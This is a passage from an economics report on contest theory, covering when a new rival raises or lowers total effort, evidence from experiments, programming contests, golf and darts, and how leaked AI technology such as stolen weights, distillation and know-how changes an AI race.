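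As the entrant's strength w grows, total spending falls towards v₁/2. It can fall below the original total only if k + k² is greater than 1, that is, if k is above (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. If the second incumbent is less than 61.8 percent as strong as the first, even an overwhelmingly strong entrant raises total spending. If the second incumbent is stronger than that, the entrant lowers total spending once w is above v₁/(k² + k − 1).

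| Incumbents' strengths | Total spending before entry | An entrant stronger than the leader lowers it if its strength is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10.00 | 10 |
| 10 and 9 | 8.55 | 14.1 |
| 10 and 8 | 7.20 | 22.7 |
| 10 and 7 | 5.95 | 52.6 |
| 10 and 5 | 3.75 | never |

For example, if two incumbents have strengths of 10 and 8, an entrant of strength 20 raises total spending from 7.2 to 7.5, while one of strength 50 lowers it to 6.

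Fang proved that removing an active player from a lottery contest always lowers total effort, so the exclusion principle does not apply there. In a lottery contest, a weak player facing a much stronger rival reduces its effort gradually instead of staying out most of the time. Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale had shown in 1998 that a cap on bids can increase total spending in an all-pay auction between two lobbyists, because it restrains the stronger one. Fang found that a cap cannot have this effect in a lottery contest.

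### Two challenges to the exclusion principle

Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, replied that the principle depends on the politician having to give the prize to the highest bidder. The politician could instead announce in advance a margin by which the strongest bidder must beat everyone else to win, with the prize otherwise going to the highest of the other bidders. The strongest bidder then adds the margin to each of its bids, while the others bid as before. Everyone's chance of winning is unchanged, and the politician collects the whole margin as extra revenue.

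The margin can be almost as large as the difference between the two highest strengths. With bidders of strength 20 and 10, the politician can collect nearly 7.5 + 10 = 17.5, compared with 10 from barring the stronger bidder and letting two bidders of strength 10 compete. Gale and Stegeman prove that, under this rule, excluding the strongest bidder never increases the politician's revenue.

Excluding the players in the middle can raise revenue. With bidders of strength 20, 10 and 2, removing the second allows a margin of almost 18 and brings total revenue to nearly 19.1, because the politician loses less from the weakest player's smaller bids than he gains from the larger margin. The rule also looks less like a sale than one in which the strongest bidder always wins. But the politician has to know how strong the top two bidders are and be able to favour one over the other. In a market or a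 patent race, nobody may be able to impose such a handicap, and the original principle is then the better guide.

The result also depends on bidders knowing one another's strengths. Gale and Stegeman note that if strengths are private and the bidders look alike beforehand, a seller does best by admitting as many as possible.

Kirkegaard reverses the principle by showing that excluding a weak player, instead of a strong one, may raise total effort. In his model, the player with the best performance wins. Each player's performance comes from either a good or a bad distribution, and spending more makes the good one more likely. For example, a company that searches harder for a subcontractor is more likely to find a good one, but can't be certain that it has.

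When two players compete, each player's best choice is the same whatever its rival does. Suppose a good subcontractor always delivers sound work, a bad one does so half the time and fails otherwise, and each player is equally likely to win a tie. Having a good subcontractor instead of a bad one raises a company's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, whether its rival has a good one or a bad one. Facing a weaker or stronger rival therefore doesn't lead either player to reduce its effort.

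Now a third company enters that is too weak to search and always has a bad subcontractor. For each original company, the gain from a good subcontractor is still 25 points if the other original company has a bad one, but only 21 points if it has a good one. The two original companies therefore search less, and the newcomer does not search at all, so total effort falls. Kirkegaard concludes that if excluding anyone from a three-player contest is beneficial, it must be the weakest player, because the remaining two will then compete as hard as they can.

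### The shape of luck

In Tullock's rule, a lower exponent means that luck matters more. Ryvkin and Drugov (2019), in *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments*, show that how total effort changes as the number of players grows depends on the kind of luck as well as the amount. In their model, identical players choose how much effort to make, a random shock raises or lowers each player's result, and the best result wins.

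A little extra effort changes the outcome only if a player's luck is about as good as the best luck among its rivals. With more rivals, the best luck among them tends to be more extreme. If luck is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large shocks are fairly common, the luckiest player is usually far ahead of the next, so close finishes become rare and players have less reason to make an effort.

Ryvkin and Drugov give an example in which the probability of a shock larger than x is 1/(1 + x). One shock in ten is larger than 9, and half of those are larger than 19. If an effort of e costs e²/2, each of k players exerts effort 2/(k(k + 1)), so total effort is 2/(k + 1).

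| Players | Each player's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.18 |

Every new player lowers total effort here, even though each is exactly as strong as the incumbents.

The general result depends on the failure rate, which is the likelihood that a shock is close to a particular size, given that it is at least that large. If the failure rate rises with the size of the shock, as it does for the normal distribution, and the cost of effort increases at least as steeply as in the example, total effort rises with the number of players. If the failure rate falls, as in the example, and the cost increases no more steeply than it does there, total effort falls with the number of players. An exponential distribution has a constant failure rate, so with the example's cost of effort, the number of players has no effect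 on total effort. For some heavy-tailed distributions, including the lognormal, the failure rate first rises and then falls, and total effort can rise with the first few entrants and fall with later ones.

When the marginal cost of effort rises steeply, players change their effort little as rivals arrive, so the newcomer's effort is more likely to outweigh the incumbents' cuts. Adding a third player to a two-player contest is a special case. If luck is symmetric, meaning that good and bad shocks of the same size are equally likely, each player makes the same effort against two rivals as against one, so the third player raises total effort by half.

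Tullock's rule is one case of this model, equivalent to a tournament in which each player's result is its spending multiplied by a random number. When Ryvkin and Drugov convert this tournament into their own model, the shocks have a rising failure rate, which is why total spending in the lottery contest increases with the number of identical players. They argue that heavy-tailed shocks are common in finance and in the sales of creative and innovative products. They suggest that a company in such a field could get more total effort from a promotion tournament or a research race by limiting the number of participants.

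## What experiments and tournaments show about adding a rival

The lottery contest model predicts that total effort rises whenever a newcomer takes part, that a player who supplies more than half of the total effort works harder while the rest ease off, and that players drop out once total effort reaches their strength. Evidence on these predictions comes from laboratory games, in which experimenters set the prize and the costs, and from golf, skiing, darts and programming contests. Players in the field contests are practised and the stakes are real, but researchers see only results, not effort.

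### Total spending in the laboratory

Anderson and Stafford (2003), in *An Experimental Analysis of Rent Seeking under Varying Competitive Conditions*, ran contests with different numbers of players, unequal costs and an entry fee. Spending rose with the number of competitors, consistent with the predicted rise in total spending, and fell when players had to pay to enter.

The theory predicts the direction of the effect better than the amounts people spend. In laboratory versions of Tullock's contest, people on average spend more than the equilibrium amount. Sometimes their combined spending exceeds the value of the prize, so the average player loses money. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, note that most laboratory all-pay auctions show the same pattern. Choices also vary widely, although the lottery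 contest has only one equilibrium. Some people spend almost nothing and others nearly all they can, and the same person's spending changes from one round to the next. Researchers have suggested mistakes and biased judgement as causes, and the overspending tends to shrink as players gain experience.

Overspending by incumbents can deter entry, because a newcomer responds to what they actually spend. In theory, two incumbents of strength 10 spend 5 between them, so an entrant of strength 6 should take part. If each incumbent spends 50% more than predicted, their total is 7.5. The entrant's first unit of effort would then bring it about 6/7.5 = 0.8, less than the 1 it spends, so it should stay out. This may be one reason why participation in Anderson and Stafford's experiment was much lower than predicted, although an entry fee also deters people who dislike risk.

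The result is different if people overspend because they enjoy winning. When players differ only in unit cost, that enjoyment would raise spending without changing who takes part. Suppose that players of strength 10, 10 and 6 compete for a prize of 10 and would each pay another 5 just to win. Every strength rises by half, to 15, 15 and 9, and so does total effort, from 5.45 to 8.18. An entrant's strength would rise from 4 to 6, and it would still stay out.

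The theory's predictions fit the evidence worst when contestants are unequal. Anderson and Stafford found no support for the prediction that unequal costs lower spending. *Heterogeneity in Rent-Seeking Contests with Multiple Stages* (2013) reports that unequal costs raised spending in elimination contests, where winners go on to meet each other. These results weaken the case for expecting a very strong entrant to lower total spending, because that prediction relies on the weaker players cutting back.

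### Extra competitors in programming contests

Boudreau and colleagues studied 755 contests that the software company TopCoder held between 2005 and 2007, with 2,775 programmers taking part. In each contest, 15 to 20 people spent 75 minutes on three problems, and the winners of cash prizes received $110 on average. TopCoder assigned people at random to virtual rooms, using as few rooms as possible with at most 20 people in each. Room size therefore depended on how the number of registrations divided by 20, not on how attractive the contest was.

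The study tests Moldovanu and Sela's model of an all-pay auction in which the best entry wins and each player knows only its own ability. A new competitor is most likely to be of middling ability. It lowers other middling players' chances of winning, so they cut their effort. The strongest players expect a large gain from the contest and can give up some of it to stay ahead, so they work harder. The weakest players already make little effort and hardly respond.

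When the number of people in a room rose from 17 to 19, the least skilled programmers' scores did not change detectably, those in the middle scored lower, and only the most skilled scored higher. The group whose scores rose made up about 5 percent of the observations, or roughly one programmer per room.

This resembles the half-share rule, under which a small rise in total effort makes at most one incumbent work harder. The match is only approximate because the rule's threshold is a better-than-even chance of winning, while the study used skill ratings, so some rooms probably held two top-rated programmers and others none. The lottery contest fits the weakest programmers less well. It implies that the weakest active player cuts effort the most for each unit rise in total effort, but these programmers did not measurably cut theirs.

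Boudreau and colleagues also used their fitted model to simulate larger changes. Going from 14 to 25 programmers lowers the average score by 41 points and raises the top score by 386. The average score in the data was 271, so the average falls by about 15 percent while the number of programmers rises by 79 percent, and the room's combined score rises by roughly half. In the model, each programmer gets 138 points regardless of the prizes. Without these points, the combined score still rises by about 30 percent. This supports the predicted rise in total effort, provided that scores are a fair measure of effort.

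The prize can matter more than the number of rivals. If the prize grows in proportion to the number of competitors in the room, the average score in the same simulation rises by 113 points instead of falling by 41.

The strength of the rivals matters too. When the simulation divides the programmers into four skill bands instead of one, the best people in the lowest band score 268 points more because they no longer compete with far stronger programmers for a prize. *When Rivalry Backfires* (2025) examines the history between competitors, using more than 4.6 million encounters among 16,846 programmers. People randomly placed among old rivals performed better on average, but the more skilled benefited more and the less skilled did worse.

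### Superstars in golf and skiing

The best-known field evidence on a strong entrant concerns Tiger Woods. Brown (2011), in *Quitters Never Win*, compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without him. When Woods played, the others scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and about 0.8 strokes worse over the whole tournament, which is roughly 0.3 percent of a four-round total of about 280 strokes. The effect varied with how well Woods was playing, and Brown found no evidence that media attention or riskier play explained it.

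The half-share rule predicts that the other golfers will ease off, since none of them has close to an even chance of winning. But the lottery contest predicts the largest cuts among weaker players, whereas Brown's effect was strongest among the top-ranked ones, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. Golf's many prizes may explain the difference. About half of the players in a typical tournament win some money, so a golfer who hopes to finish fortieth loses much less when Woods enters than one who hopes to finish first.

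Later work has cast doubt on whether the effect exists. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, report an objection that Connolly and Rendleman raised in 2014. Players in the same tournament face the same weather and hole positions, so their scores rise and fall together. Treating the scores as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Connolly and Rendleman allowed for this, added tournaments missing from Brown's data, and found that the result did not hold up. In 2009, however, they had reported that golfers did worse when Woods was playing.

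The adjustments matter because the raw gap is large. Babington and colleagues find that golfers scored 3 to 6 strokes worse in tournaments with Woods, before adjusting for the difficulty of the courses he chose to play. An effect of 0.8 strokes remains after other factors account for most of that gap, so small changes in method can remove it.

Babington and colleagues repeated Brown's analysis and extended it to women's golf and to men's and women's alpine skiing, with Annika Sörenstam, Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn as the stars. For men's golf, their estimates were close to Brown's, but they could not rule out that Woods had no effect on highly ranked players. They found no robust effect in the other sports. An effect should have been easier to find in skiing than in golf. Maier's and Vonn's closest rivals earned at most about half as much prize money in a season as they did, while Woods's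 closest rival in 2005 earned 75 percent as much as he did. The winner of a ski race also takes about a third of the prize money, compared with 18 percent in golf. In women's skiing, the study even found weak evidence that low-ranked racers did better against Vonn.

Some studies look instead at the golfers who played alongside Woods. *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods* (2008) reports that they scored 0.462 strokes per round worse than normal between 1998 and 2001. Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo, whose 2009 study Babington and colleagues describe, used the tour's nearly random grouping of players and found no such effect. Neither result is much evidence about incentives, because a golfer competes with Woods for the prize wherever on the course he plays. A difference between Woods's playing partners and other golfers would more likely come from nerves or crowds.

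### Favourites and underdogs at darts

Darts allows a sharper test because each match has only two players and researchers can measure both. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) uses 4,776 professional matches from 2010 to 2020. The draw pairs stronger and weaker players at random, so the ability gap varies by chance.

In the lottery contest, a wider gap between two players reduces the effort of both. As predicted, underdogs threw worse, even when the gap was moderate. Contrary to the theory, favourites threw moderately better as the gap widened, particularly in the first half of the match. Brox and Goller suggest that favourites may choke in close matches, or may try harder against weak opponents because they would regret losing to them. If choking is the reason, the scores reflect nerves more than effort, and the half-share rule may still hold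 for calm choices, such as how much to spend.

Brox and Goller also studied the small advantage of throwing first. When the underdog threw first, the underdog performed better and the favourite performed no worse. Favourites did perform worse when a strong opponent was waiting in the next round. A strong newcomer can therefore reduce an incumbent's performance before the two meet, because winning the current round is worth less if the next one will be hard to win.

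### Weak players who keep competing

Evidence on whether weak players drop out is mixed. In Anderson and Stafford's experiment, both unequal costs and the entry fee reduced the number of participants, as predicted. But many weak players who have entered a contest keep competing when theory predicts they will stop.

Rewards for people who do not win can explain some of this. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that their programmers were competing for rewards down to tenth place, although only the top two received cash. TopCoder publishes each person's skill rating, and employers such as Microsoft and Google use it to find talent. In the estimated model, everyone starts with 138 points, about half of the average score, which also suggests that people put in some effort with no prospect of a prize. The lottery contest model has a single prize and no other reward, so a weak player has no such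 reason to stay.

A field that includes weak players can look more competitive than it is, because the strong players may respond only to rivals who have a chance of overtaking them.

### Falling behind in an AI race

Players who are behind can also take risks instead of giving up. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. Of the 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment.

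In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. The winner then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser didn't face this risk, so a player who was sure to lose had no reason to choose Safe.

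The experiment always had two players, and neither could leave, so it does not directly test any of the three predictions. It comes closest to testing the prediction that weak players exit, because it shows what people do when they are losing and cannot withdraw.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for either of their two preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe about equally often when the maximum risk was 60 percent (55.8 percent of the time) and when it was 90 percent (56.4 percent), and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. In a group that the experimenters added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

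The finding in the paper's title comes from an additional, unplanned analysis. Its clearest result is the effect of the rival's last move. In the fullest version of the analysis, when a player had just chosen Safe and the race was about level, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round raised by about 80 percent the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next.

The effect of falling behind is weaker and depends on what both players had just done. Summing the coefficients in the same version gives these estimates.

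| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step further behind |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | +34% |
| Safe | Unsafe | +8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | −16% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −19% |

Only the first row supports the title. Its effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). When a player and their rival had both just chosen Safe, the player was more likely to take risks the further behind they were. People who had already chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose it again when behind. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, not effects of one round's choice on the next, since each choice depends on the whole race so far.

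In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models compete in races of two to five players. The frequency of Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs, so these results are a poor guide to how people or companies would respond to an additional rival.

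### From individuals to firms

The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to firms than the magnitude. A firm can double its research budget, but a golfer who is already concentrating can't double his effort, so an effect that changes golf scores by 0.3 percent could change a firm's spending by much more. Firms also have more at stake than £2 or $110, and more time to calculate how much to spend.

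It is harder to say whether firms overspend. In laboratory contests, people overspend less as they gain experience, and a firm cannot keep losing money indefinitely. But most firms enter a particular race only once, so their managers may have little practice judging how much to spend.

TopCoder's rooms also had 15 to 20 people, whereas many industries have two to five serious competitors. One more person in a room made little difference to anyone's chances, but a strong entrant to such an industry has a much larger effect on the contest than any change Boudreau and colleagues observed. Their simulations extend the same pattern up to 25 programmers, but their data don't show what happens when a third competitor joins two.

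Brox and Goller cite some evidence from business. Chan, Li and Pierce (2014) found that differences in ability among salespeople hurt a company's performance when it rewarded individuals but helped when it rewarded teams. Gross (2020) found that in commercial logo design contests, some competition made designers more creative but very intense competition made them less so. Ammann, Horsch and Oesch (2016) found that competitors performed better when a chief executive's status suddenly changed. Only this last study is about rivalry between firms, and its result contrasts with the discouragement Brown reported in golf.

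The evidence from individuals is least helpful for predicting when a firm will exit. A darts player can't leave a match, and a programmer who stays in a contest gives up only the rest of a 75-minute session. A firm that falls behind can move its money and staff to another business, so it has a stronger reason to leave. It may also have a reason to stay, because in many markets the second and third firms still make a profit, much as lower-placed golfers still win prize money.

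## What leaked AI technology gives its recipient

A company that falls behind in an AI race can also try to obtain its rivals' technology. Leakage occurs when others obtain an AI developer's technology without its consent, by stealing a model or know-how or by copying a model's outputs. A leak can give the recipient a head start, meaning capability it does not have to build. It can also lower the cost of further progress, because better training methods or data let the recipient get more from each dollar it spends. These two kinds of help affect a contest differently, and many leaks provide both.

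### A head start

Suppose a player in the lottery contest receives h units of finished effort for nothing and adds y units of its own. Its effort is then z = h + y, and total effort, Y, includes h. In units of its own cost, its expected payoff is

v × z/Y − (z − h)

The player saves h whatever it does next, so the saving does not affect its best choice of z. If it would have supplied more than h without the leak, it still reaches the same level of effort, with the head start replacing h units of its own. Its rivals therefore face the same total as before.

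A player that would have supplied less than h can't hand back the surplus. It spends nothing, and its effort is h. Its share function becomes

s = 1 − Y/v or h/Y, whichever is larger

Both expressions fall as total effort grows, so the contest still has exactly one equilibrium.

If two incumbents of strength 10 face a recipient of strength 8, total effort without a leak is 2/(1/10 + 1/10 + 1/8) ≈ 6.15, of which the recipient supplies 1.42. If a leak gives the recipient a head start of 1, it supplies only 0.42 itself, and total effort, including the head start, is still 6.15. This saves the recipient money but does not make the contest more competitive. A head start of 2 is more than the recipient would have supplied, so it stops spending and total effort rises to 6.53.

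A recipient of strength 4 would stay out without a leak, because the two incumbents already supply 5. Given a head start of 1, it has a share of 1/Y, and the three shares must add up to one:

2 − Y/5 + 1/Y = 1

Y² − 5Y − 5 = 0

The solution is Y ≈ 5.85. The recipient now wins 17.1 percent of the time without spending anything. Another unit of its own effort would cost 1 and return only 4 × 4.85/5.85² ≈ 0.57, so the recipient adds no effort.

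Although the total including h rises from 5 to 5.85, the incumbents' own effort falls 3 percent, to 4.85. The higher total means each incumbent is less likely to win, but it overstates how much new research the race produces, because a copy only repeats work already done.

A larger leak widens this difference. If the recipient obtains everything that one incumbent would have supplied, h is 2.5 and the total rises to 6.83, slightly more than the 6.67 that a full rival of strength 10 would produce. The incumbents' combined effort falls from 5 to 4.33. The recipient's chance of winning is 36.6 percent, compared with 31.7 percent for each incumbent, because both incumbents reduced their effort after the leak. These figures assume that the incumbents know about the leak when they choose their efforts. If they do not, their combined effort stays at 5.

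### A lower cost of further progress

Suppose the leak instead raises the recipient's strength from 4 to 8, for example by halving its unit cost. The recipient then takes part, supplying 1.42 units of effort, and total effort rises from 5 to 6.15.

To compare spending, we can assume the prize is worth 10 to everyone. The incumbents' unit cost is then 1, and the leak lowers the recipient's from 2.5 to 1.25.

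| What the leak supplies | Total effort, including h | Incumbents' own effort | Recipient's own effort | Recipient's chance of winning | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Head start of 1 | 5.85 | 4.85 | 0 | 17.1% | 4.85 |
| Strength of 8 | 6.15 | 4.73 | 1.42 | 23.1% | 6.51 |
| Both | 6.15 | 4.73 | 0.42 | 23.1% | 5.26 |

The recipient has a better chance of winning with the lower cost but a higher expected payoff with the head start (1.71, compared with 0.53). The lower cost makes more effort worthwhile, and the cost of that effort reduces the payoff.

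If the recipient would otherwise stay out, any head start raises the total, but a lower cost has no effect unless it raises the recipient's strength above the incumbents' total effort. Here that requires a unit cost below 2. A leak that cuts the cost by 15 percent, from 2.5 to about 2.13, leaves the recipient out and the total at 5.

In a race with several rounds, a head start loses value as the others advance. Suppose the next contest is for a prize four times as large, so the strengths are 40, 40 and 16, and the recipient still has only the finished work it obtained before. The total is then 20.95, compared with 20 without the recipient, and the recipient's chance of winning falls from 17.1 percent in the earlier contest to 4.8 percent. If the leak had lowered the recipient's cost instead, its strength would be 32 and its chance of winning would still be 23.1 percent, provided the leaked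 methods worked as well at the larger scale.

### Stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what the model can do. The US research organisation RAND (2024) explains in its study of how to protect weights that they combine the results of large investments in data, algorithms and compute (the processing power used for training). It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

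Anyone who wants to reproduce the weights needs all of these inputs. According to RAND, a thief who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough compute to run the model. RAND estimated that this compute costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The architecture is the structure that the developer chooses before training. It is harder to protect than the weights because it is much less information and many employees need to know it, and a thief might also work it out from the weights.

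Stolen weights are therefore the clearest example of a head start. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites the leak of a Meta model in 2023 and the leak in January 2024 of a model from the French company Mistral that performed nearly as well as GPT-4.

Stolen weights can lower the thief's costs, but they do not show it how to build a better model, because they do not include the training data or the code that produced them. The thief can adapt the model to new tasks with a little extra training. It can also use the model to generate training data for a successor, with no usage limits and no risk that the developer will close its account. The model can help with research too, to the extent that the thief has the compute to run it.

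### Copied outputs

Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but competitors can also distill those models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

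MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. According to Anthropic, all three campaigns targeted Claude's strongest abilities, including multi-step reasoning, using software tools and writing code. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced reasoning examples for training. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

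Other evidence suggests that the practice is widespread. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US security agencies have accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from American models, including GPT, Gemini and Grok. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) adds that companies may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily, but that stopping a competitor from buying other people's conversations with a model is much harder.

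These accusations come from Anthropic, which sells the copied model, and from the government of a rival country. Anthropic also supports export controls on advanced chips and presents the campaigns as an argument for them. It says the Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on copying but does not measure how large that part is.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates how much compute distillation can save. It examines smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen model that DeepSeek trained using its own reasoning model, R1. These distilled models needed several times less compute in the first stage of training to reach the same score on a test of difficult science questions, and at least hundreds of times less on a mathematics test. Epoch AI warns against relying on single tests and looks for savings that hold across many of them. One model, Olmo 3, outperformed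 the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used methods other than distillation, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound. Its overall estimate, which it calls a weak guess, is that distillation can reduce the compute needed by several times, but not by ten times.

Copying a model takes little data by the standards of AI training. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The size of the recipient's model matters more than the amount of data. R1 uses 37 billion parameters (weights) to produce each token, and its smaller distilled copies performed worse.

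| Model | Parameters used per token | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled copy | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled copy | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled copy | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled copy | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Every copy scored lower than the original. In the contest model, copying outputs is therefore like lowering the recipient's cost up to a limit. The recipient still has its usual cost for anything beyond what it can learn from the copied model. If the recipient has a strength of 8 for its first 0.8 units of effort and 4 after that, it supplies exactly 0.8 units and total effort is 5.70, less than the 6.15 that a strength of 8 would produce without the limit.

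The limit rises whenever the copied developer releases a better model. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Repeated copying can renew a head start that would otherwise lose its value, as long as the developer keeps selling access to its best model. Epoch AI notes that frontier companies could instead keep their most powerful models private or offer them only to selected customers.

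### Know-how

Technology also spreads through employees changing jobs, gossip between researchers and published papers, mostly without theft. Epoch AI gives two examples of how quickly others can rebuild an advance once they know it is possible. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months, some of them with several times less compute.

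Know-how is the purest example of a lower cost, because the recipient gains nothing until it puts the know-how to use. A company that learned all of a rival's methods on the day the rival released a model would still have to train its own. Epoch AI supposes this would take about three months, during which the rival would keep improving.

Some methods also help rich companies more than poor ones. For example, the Transformer, the design that most language models use, saves proportionately more compute as training runs get larger. Know-how also moves in both directions between large and small developers, since large developers read the academic literature and hire researchers from smaller ones.

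A method that everyone adopts does little to help a laggard join the contest. If it raises every player's strength by 20 percent, two incumbents go from strength 10 to 12 and a laggard goes from 4 to 4.8. The incumbents' total effort rises from 5 to 6, and the laggard still stays out. A leak lets a laggard in only if it narrows the gap between the laggard's costs and the incumbents'.

### How far recipients trail the frontier

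Nobody publishes measurements of what particular leaks have transferred. The best indirect evidence is how far Chinese models, and models with open weights that anyone can download, trail the most advanced closed models. The two groups overlap heavily, and they include the companies that Anthropic accused of copying. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared open and closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and it has made the same comparison between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its later measurements, and the UK's AI Security Institute published its own in July 2026 in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

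| Comparison | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, many kinds of task, since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Chinese and US models, many kinds of task, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) and closed models, short hacking tasks | AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, long simulated attacks | AISI | just under 7 months |
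| Open and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (open) and closed models, hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes the two GLM models. AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed. It treats the long simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used fewer of them, and it cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

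Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI leads disappear within months, citing a performance gap between US and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Epoch AI's figures support only part of this. Rivals match any given American model within months, but the United States has stayed ahead by releasing better ones. Every model that has led Epoch's index since 2023 is American, and the American lead has never been shorter than four months.

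A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the frontier moves quickly. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

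The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to the news site The Decoder, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, possibly because of distillation. The result would fit a model that had learned little beyond what its developer chose to copy, but the test cannot show where Kimi K3's abilities came from. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot accepts that Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but claims that it beats some advanced closed models at particular tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch.

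The gap between open and frontier models also limits how much a stolen model is worth. A thief could have downloaded the best open model for free, so by these measurements stealing a frontier model puts the thief only about four to seven months further ahead. The head start is larger if the developer has not yet released the stolen model.

### What the recipient still needs

A follower that stays a steady distance behind the leader is advancing at the leader's pace, and some followers do this with far less training compute. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2 on the index, compared with 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with about one eleventh as much compute as GPT-5, though it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

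It is hard to tell how much of this saving came from copying. Training methods improved across the industry in those six months, and some companies waste compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used more than 80 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5, yet Grok 4 scores slightly lower.

These figures cover only the training of the final model. AI developers use most of their compute for experiments, such as testing whether a new method works at a larger scale. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that what they learn from others has not replaced their own research. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the two companies combined.

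Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. AISI's long simulated attacks used up to 100 million tokens each. At the developers' advertised prices, an attack of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A recipient that only wants to run a stolen model therefore needs little compute, unless it has many users.

A developer that distills another model still needs chips to train its own model on the copied outputs, and Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Epoch AI adds that copied outputs alone are unlikely to teach a model to reason well across a wide range of tasks. That usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires its own practice tasks and the compute to run them.

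US export controls make these chips harder for Chinese companies to obtain, though some smuggle them or rent computing power through the cloud. Epoch AI thinks the gap in compute is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. It is less sure about the longer run, because China may catch up in making its own chips.

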